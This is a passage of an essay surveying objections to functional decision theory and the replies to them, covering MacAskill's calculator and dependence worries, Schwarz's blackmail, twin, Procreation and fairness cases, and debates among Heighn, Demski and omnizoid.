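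That difference matters for MacAskill's next objection. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion, that makes people inclined to take one box and also causes money to be in the opaque box. Under FDT, one should take both boxes. He then imagines the process changing gradually until it becomes a predictor. At some point FDT's recommendation must switch to taking one box, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could change what one ought to do.

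Heighn replies that there is no jump, because it doesn't matter how much like an agent the process is. If somebody merely looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly, FDT still takes both boxes, so MacAskill was wrong to presume that adding such a person would change FDT's advice. But if the series ends with an accurate model of your reasoning, there must still be a first stage that counts as a model, and the jump occurs there instead.

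Vaniver and Demski accept the jump and consider it harmless. If one hotel's price rises gradually, you eventually switch to the other, and nobody finds this paradoxical. CDT's advice also changes suddenly as an agent slowly becomes more confident in one causal explanation than another.

When a tiny change in price makes you switch hotels, the two hotels are almost equally good, so the change has only a tiny effect on how much is at stake. Newcomb's problem works the same way if dependence comes in degrees. Let q be the probability that the prediction follows your decision. Taking one box gains q times $1 million and costs $1,000, so the advice changes at q = 0.1%, where the two choices are worth the same. If dependence is all or nothing, and the agent knows exactly when it begins, the value of taking one box rises by nearly $1 million at a single stage, and the comparison with hotels fails.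 Vaniver's answer therefore requires a notion of partial dependence, or at least uncertainty about dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how to measure either.

### Two calculators

MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about what depends on what. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the minus sign means "negative" there too, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators compute the same thing in different notation. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that which algorithm a machine runs depends on how we interpret it, so whether a predictor has run your algorithm also depends on interpretation.

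Heighn argues in the 2021 defence that the calculators run different algorithms that share a part. Both work out the sum, and the foreign one then flips the sign, whatever anyone takes the sign to mean. The comment apparently by Armstrong replaces the question of sameness with the question of whether relabelling can turn one machine's behaviour into the other's, which it obviously can here. In the same way, it doesn't matter if you say "two-box" and your simulation says "deux boîtes". You and the simulation may differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences don't affect what goes in the box.

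These replies answer the calculator example, because you can work out either display from the other without knowing what the foreigners mean by their sign, but they don't answer MacAskill's harder example. On many accounts of computation, a physical system runs an algorithm if *some* mapping connects the system's states to the algorithm's steps, and such mappings are easy to find. Part of the US economy might therefore happen to match your decision function. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, which could matter far more than whatever is in the boxes.

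Demski agrees that a satisfactory account mustn't have this consequence, and doesn't offer one. He thinks he needs a fact about which computations are running even apart from FDT, because he suspects that whether an organism is suffering depends on it. This reason is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that minds are computations. He also notes that Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, already let different agents describe the same problem differently, so FDT could tolerate some disagreement about dependence too. But he grants that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

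### Supposing that arithmetic is different

Even if we knew exactly which systems run the agent's function, FDT would still require us to suppose something impossible, like 6288 plus 1048 not being 7336. Schwarz raises three difficulties with this.

Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, the false supposition that FDT recommends taking two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

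His second difficulty concerns the agent's probabilities. When she supposes the false output, she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies a different output. Her probabilities then break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain, so they aren't probabilities in the usual sense, which are the weights used to calculate expected utility.

Schwarz also asks whether FDT, if it gave a different answer in one problem, would still give the same answers in all the others. If its other answers would change too, FDT might recommend an act in the first problem because of the advantages of some other act in an unrelated problem.

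*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that supposing the false sum leaves open much of what else would be true. If the sum is taken literally, you can subtract the same number from both sides until 0 isn't equal to 0. Or addition might work normally except on that one pair of numbers, in which case 1 + 6288 + 1047 could still be 7336. Or "1048" might name some other number. The essay also proposes a way to use Schwarz's first difficulty. If a false supposition lets you prove everything, including 0 = 1, then you could throw out every supposed recommendation that leads to 0 = 1 and keep the one that doesn't, which must be what FDT really recommends. But FDT is meant to reach its recommendation by comparing what would happen under each output, and this method assumes that it already has one. The essay predicts that the idea will fail.

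Demski concedes most of the charge. He says the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it. Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims one hasn't yet proved or refuted. It partly answers Schwarz's second difficulty, because it doesn't require certainty about everything one's beliefs imply, but so far it has produced something closer to EDT than to the suppositions FDT needs. Demski also mentions simplified theories in which an agent's possibilities come from what she can prove. The suppositions are well defined in these theories, which shows that the idea is coherent in some settings, but the theories don't use the graphs FDT relies on.

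Demski's main defence was that the rival theories have the same problem. He argued that physics is mathematics, so supposing that a physical event had gone differently, as followers of CDT do all the time, is also supposing a mathematical falsehood. Another commenter replied that one can describe a physical system by its state and the laws by which it changes, and then ask what follows if the state suddenly becomes something else. This breaks a physical law at one moment, but the question has a definite answer. Demski withdrew the argument, saying that the point needs more than "physics is math". He still has a case against EDT, since an agent who can prove what she will do gives every other act a probability of zero, and it's unclear what those acts would then be evidence of.

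In a related objection, Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT requires us to imagine the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same, which they consider impossible. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. When he asks what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function selected one box. He also points out that the versions of CDT by David Lewis, James Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't need impossible suppositions.

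Schwarz also wonders why FDT needs impossible suppositions, when the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which is merely false. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in a passage that *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes, that it isn't enough for the agent to imagine herself running another function, because she also has to imagine everyone who predicted the old one predicting differently. This is a good answer for a twin who runs the old function independently of her, but a much weaker one for the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who was modelling her and would have modelled whatever function she had. Schwarz's simpler supposition might therefore be enough for the cases that made FDT famous.

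Pragmatic FDT, a variant from July 2026, drops impossible suppositions and the search for a general definition of "same algorithm". The agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth. She then looks for parts of the world that match her own decision process under some relabelling, using ordinary means such as inspecting the code, testing both systems on many inputs or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. For each match, she finds the policy that would be best if the other system followed it too, and discounts the gain by the chance that the match is illusory. She adopts the best such policy if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

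This handles the earlier cases fairly well. The calculators match. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so the agent ignores the economy. She takes both boxes when the predictor looks only at nationality and one box when the predictor simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to detect the simulation, she takes one box inside it and both outside. She also weights each match by its probability, which provides the degrees that Vaniver's hotel comparison requires.

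The drawback is that the right choice now depends on which matches an agent can find, so two agents with the same goals may rightly choose differently in the same problem. The proposal acknowledges this. It also acknowledges that a predictor who rewarded agents for choosing their second-best policy would defeat it. A critic can object that the agent must still treat a prediction made long ago as though her choice determined it, and that the proposal makes this a rule of the theory instead of deriving it from an account of impossible worlds. The rule makes the theory much easier to apply, but it gives MacAskill no new reason to take Left, which the proposal still defends as a loss that a good policy occasionally requires.

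## Replies to Schwarz on blackmail, procreation and success

Schwarz published his objections a year before MacAskill described Bomb. Schwarz's cases involve blackmail, prison and parenthood, and the replies to them have become an argument about what it means for one decision theory to do better than another.

### Paying the blackmailer

You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. You are certain you'll never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who would refuse seldom attract blackmailers. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone who is already being blackmailed.

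Heighn replied in January 2022 that followers of FDT never face this choice, since the blackmailer would know that they won't pay. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is reliable but not infallible. Some followers of FDT will therefore receive the demand, refuse and face ruin, while a follower of CDT in the same position loses a dollar.

By 2023 Heighn was allowing for errors. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser once in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) cases, and exposure costs $1 million. Refusing then costs 10⁻⁹⁴ dollars on average, while paying costs almost exactly $1. Heighn adds that FDT would recommend paying if the blackmailer wrote to everybody and refusers happened to be that rare.

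With less extreme numbers, FDT's advice depends heavily on the blackmailer's skill. Suppose he targets everyone who would pay, and targets refusers with probability e. Refusing costs e times $1 million and paying costs $1, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below one in a million. Few real blackmailers can judge character that well. A commenter called James made a similar point on Schwarz's blog in 2022 and accused him of a major mistake. Schwarz agreed that FDT sometimes recommends paying, but his objection needs only one possible case in which the blackmailer is good enough and FDT recommends refusing, and there clearly is one.

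Heighn's surviving claim is that people who would refuse lose less on average than people who would pay, if the blackmailer is good enough at predicting who would pay. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better by this measure, but he doesn't accept that this gives someone who has already received the demand a reason to refuse.

### Perhaps you are only hypothetical

In January 2019 dxu, a LessWrong commenter, tried to supply that reason with an argument that starts from a hypothetical chess game. Omega predicts how a game between you and Garry Kasparov would go, and gives you $500 if you would win. Nobody plays the game, but the money depends on how you would play it. One could also tell the story from the point of view of the hypothetical player, who suddenly finds herself in a white void, facing Kasparov across a board, and doesn't know she is hypothetical.

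dxu thinks the blackmail story is open to the same reading. The "you" in it might be the real victim, or might be the hypothetical one whose response the blackmailer is working out. If you pay, you are almost certainly real. If you refuse, you are very probably hypothetical, and the real you never hears from the blackmailer. On this view, you are choosing which of the two to be.

Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood dxu's point but found no argument that it mattered to rational choice.

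Another LessWrong commenter objected, much as a reader did about Bomb, that you can wonder whether you are a simulation but not whether you exist. If the blackmailer does create a conscious simulation, CDT may also recommend refusing, because a simulated victim who cares about the real victim can *cause* the blackmailer to leave the real victim alone by refusing.

dxu had anticipated part of this, granting that a predictor might not create anyone with a point of view, and answering that novelists write from the perspective of unreal people all the time. They do, but a character in a novel doesn't have to decide anything. The chess game shows that real outcomes can depend on what someone would do in a situation that never arises. A follower of CDT already believes that, which is why she'd like the blackmailer to have thought her a refuser.

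### Twins, and changing what people want

In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the police have arrested Twinky and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Twinky cares only about her own sentence, and whatever her clone does, she serves less time by confessing. A follower of CDT therefore confesses, but a follower of FDT stays silent because her clone's choice comes from the same decision function as her own.

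Schwarz had listed staying silent among FDT's "insane recommendations". This baffled Heighn, since two followers of FDT serve one year each and two followers of CDT serve five each. Schwarz then called the case tricky and withdrew the word "insane" for it, but he still thinks that Twinky should confess. Of his cases, this one helps the defenders most. Twinky doesn't know what her clone will do, so following FDT doesn't require her to ignore anything she has seen, and a follower of EDT would stay silent too.

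Schwarz would rather get cooperation by changing what agents want. Suppose Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. Her silence then reduces their combined sentence from ten years to two if the clone also stays silent, and leaves it at ten if the clone confesses, so even a follower of CDT has good reason to stay silent. Likewise, a blackmail victim with enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer than submit. Schwarz says that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares about others.

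Heighn objected that giving the agents different feelings solves a different problem, noting that the chess computer Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov by redefining the opening position as a win. Heighn also thought the changes were ad hoc, since Twinky needs compassion and the blackmail victim needs pride. Schwarz replied that he meant to change the problem, because people with such feelings often do better for themselves than egoists do.

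Heighn is right that this doesn't tell a selfish Twinky what to do, but Schwarz has already said that she should confess. The proposal about feelings addresses a different worry, that CDT must be wrong because cooperative people prosper, by showing that they can prosper without following FDT.

How much this matters depends on how often people face problems that feelings don't solve. Schwarz's caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he says the problem practically never comes up. A commenter on his 2022 post disagreed, arguing that people constantly decide whether to trust us by judging our character. Schwarz answered that such cases resemble Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison, and that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and doing the right thing.

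A commenter under omnizoid's *contra heighn contra me contra functional decision theory* (2023) went further than Dai on self-centred preferences by suggesting that the whole dispute is about whether an agent values all her copies or only the one she finds herself to be. Someone objected that Twinky, in the original story, doesn't value her clone at all, yet FDT still recommends silence. The commenter agreed that the twin case was stronger for FDT and limited the suggestion to cases like Bomb, where one copy suffers so that another benefits.

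### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, you know that having a child would make you miserable, though you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended staying childless, there is a significant chance that you wouldn't exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having the child. A follower of CDT with the same father stays childless and happy.

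To see when this conclusion follows, suppose a childless life is worth 10 to you, life as a miserable parent 1, and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that your father's choice matches yours.

- If your decision function outputs "have a child", you exist with probability p and are miserable. The expected value is p.
- If it outputs "stay childless", you exist only if your father chose differently from you. The expected value is 10(1 − p).

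FDT recommends having the child when p > 10(1 − p), so p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. At 95%, having the child is worth 0.95 and staying childless 0.5, so FDT recommends the child. At 80%, the values are 0.8 and 2, and it recommends staying childless. With these numbers, a merely "significant" probability of not existing isn't enough for Schwarz's conclusion. A follower of CDT takes her existence as given, so she compares 10 with 1 and stays childless.

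James and others thought the case impossible because your father would have had your reason to have a child only if his own father had also followed FDT, and so on back through the generations. The first follower of FDT in the family would have had no such reason, so he would not have had a child. Schwarz pointed out that he had written only that you have reason to *believe* your father faced the same choice. This removes the contradiction, although it's hard to imagine what would make anyone 91% sure of that.

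Heighn objects that Procreation gives the two agents different problems, because the follower of FDT has a father who shares her theory and the follower of CDT doesn't. Heighn therefore offers a reversed version in which the father followed CDT. In this version, Heighn claims, a follower of FDT lives happily without children, while a follower of CDT doesn't exist, because her father had no children either. But a father who follows CDT stays childless whichever theory his child would have followed. His choice therefore rules out both children or neither, so the reversed version doesn't favour FDT.

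Heighn's other revision, Procreation*, works better. In this version, your father followed whatever theory you follow. Followers of FDT have children and live miserably, and followers of CDT mostly don't exist. With the numbers above and p at 95%, FDT scores 0.95 and CDT 0.5.

This reply replaces Schwarz's case with Procreation* instead of answering it. Schwarz asked what an engineer would build if she wanted her agent to do well over its lifetime. He used Procreation to show that she wouldn't always build a follower of FDT, because FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT *in general* recommends it, not just that this one agent would do it. In Procreation, the father has already made his choice, and the engineer can give his child a happier life by making the child follow CDT. In Procreation*, the engineer is in effect choosing a theory for the whole family.

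When omnizoid said that followers of FDT could do better by following CDT, Heighn answered that following CDT wasn't one of the options (*The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*). But staying childless was an option, and anyone who exists and stays childless gets the payoff of 10. Heighn can deny this only by supposing that the father's choice would have changed too, and the two disagree about whether to suppose that.

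### Cutting off your legs

The same exchange produced a more brutal case, in which a predictor creates only people who he predicts will cut off their own legs once they exist. Living with legs is better than living without them, and either is better than never existing. Heighn accepts that a follower of FDT would cut off her legs, and defends that choice.

The defense is that asking what kind of agent to be is the same as asking what to do, because doing something requires a decision procedure that does it, and having that procedure makes you the type of agent who does it. This is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the advantage of being a leg-cutter came before the cutting. A leg-cutter who turned out to be an exception and didn't cut could keep both the advantage and her legs.

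omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, insists that you make decisions only after you exist, when there is no longer any chance that you won't. Heighn, in *the omnizoid heighn fdt debate 5*, replies that the predictor ran your decision procedure before creating you, so you also made the decision in his head. omnizoid can grant that the predictor ran it. By the time anyone has legs to cut off, he has finished.

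One reader asked omnizoid to explain, without the word "rational", what the two sides still disagree about. Both agree that followers of FDT get more money in Newcomb's problem, face blackmail less often, and do worse when they do face it. Another reader gave much the same answer as MacAskill, that CDT addresses a question about acts and FDT a different question about decision algorithms.

*Coherent care* rejects this kind of truce, arguing that an agent is centrally a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose. The truce is also difficult to apply in practice, because the person holding the knife has one choice to make and still needs to know which question to ask.

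### Which outcomes to compare

Heighn thinks the measure of success is given in the problems themselves. A commenter had quoted Caspar Oesterheld, who argues that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories and that finding one is probably as hard as finding the right theory. Heighn replied that the utilities are a clear metric in the twin case.

The utilities rank the outcomes, but they don't determine which outcomes to compare. If we compare pairs of clones, those who stay silent each serve one year in prison and those who confess each serve five. If we hold the clone's choice fixed and change only Twinky's, confession saves her one year if the clone stays silent and five if the clone confesses.

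Heighn also proposed an experiment to prove that EDT is wrong, using the XOR Blackmail problem. Your house may have termites, which would cost you $1 million. An honest predictor who knows whether it has them sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. EDT recommends paying when you receive the letter, since paying is evidence that the house has no termites. FDT recommends refusing, since paying doesn't affect whether it has them.

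Heighn imagines 1,000 people playing, half of them with termites. If all 1,000 are payers, they lose an average of $500,500, and if all are refusers, they lose an average of $500,000, so refusing looks better. But if we count only the people who receive a letter, paying looks better, because the payers among them have no termites and lose $1,000 each, while the refusers all have termites and lose $1 million each. Oesterheld's point is that we have to decide whom to count before the experiment can show anything.

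Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. CDT generally wins by that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right test. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and lists eight ways to make "better decision theory" precise. CDT does best if we imagine a miracle overriding the agent's programming at the moment of choice, while EDT does best if we compare how people who actually make each choice fare. The essay concludes that there is no fact about which theory is right, just as there is none about which programming language is right. Even without accepting that conclusion, we can see that "the utilities" alone can't settle which theory is better.

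### Fair problems and the 2026 exchange

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is superior in fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on her theory. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence they mean. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do best. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz grants that FDT does best in many fair problems on one reading, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

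omnizoid, who also blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, took up this argument in June 2026. Bentham's Bulldog says that defenders can always restrict the comparison to utility that depends on the agent's algorithm, but followers of CDT can equally restrict it to utility that the agent causes. Each theory then wins by its own standard. The essay also improves the leg case by removing the comparison with never existing. Everyone falls asleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those who, he predicts, will cut off a leg thirty years after waking. When the time comes, you have been awake for thirty years, and FDT still recommends the knife.

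*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) replies that fairness isn't special pleading. Much of the reply concerns Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's case of the demon who rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem. FDT does badly there only if the demon's simulation of you wrongly believes it faces the original problem. If we allow such deception, we must also allow Newcomb's Apology, in which a predictor deceives the simulation and rewards people who would take one box.

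| Problem | Follower of FDT gets | Follower of CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out, and so do cases that reward people for holding a particular theory. That leaves the fair problems, and FDT agents do better in many of them.

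Part of this is convincing. Schwarz calls Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge completely analogous, but the prize in Newcomb's problem depends on what you do in that problem, while the prize in Revenge depends on what you would do in a different one. If a demon rewarded taking both boxes in the same problem, followers of FDT would take both and get rich like everyone else. Still, nothing guarantees that Revenge and Apology are equally likely, and the critics don't accept that the remaining problems are all fair.

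The defence also leaves FDT without an answer to Newcomb's problem until someone specifies which other problems the agent might face and how much weight each one gets. Suppose she might face a small Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the opaque box, or a Revenge problem in which $1 billion depends on what she would do in the small one. If she cares equally about the two, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* has her take both boxes even in the small problem. Schwarz made much the same point in 2022, when he said that we can't tell whether a disposition to take one box is advantageous without knowing more about the world.

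The reply finally gives examples from real life. An employer may hire you only if she thinks you won't slack off, and a driver may rescue you from the desert only if he thinks you'll pay. A commenter objected that FDT might not recommend paying an ordinary human driver. The driver reads your face and doesn't run your decision function, so his guess may depend on that function no more than the guess of a predictor who checks passports does. The commenter later became unsure about this objection, because your face may show what you believe you will do, and that belief may depend on what your decision function would output.
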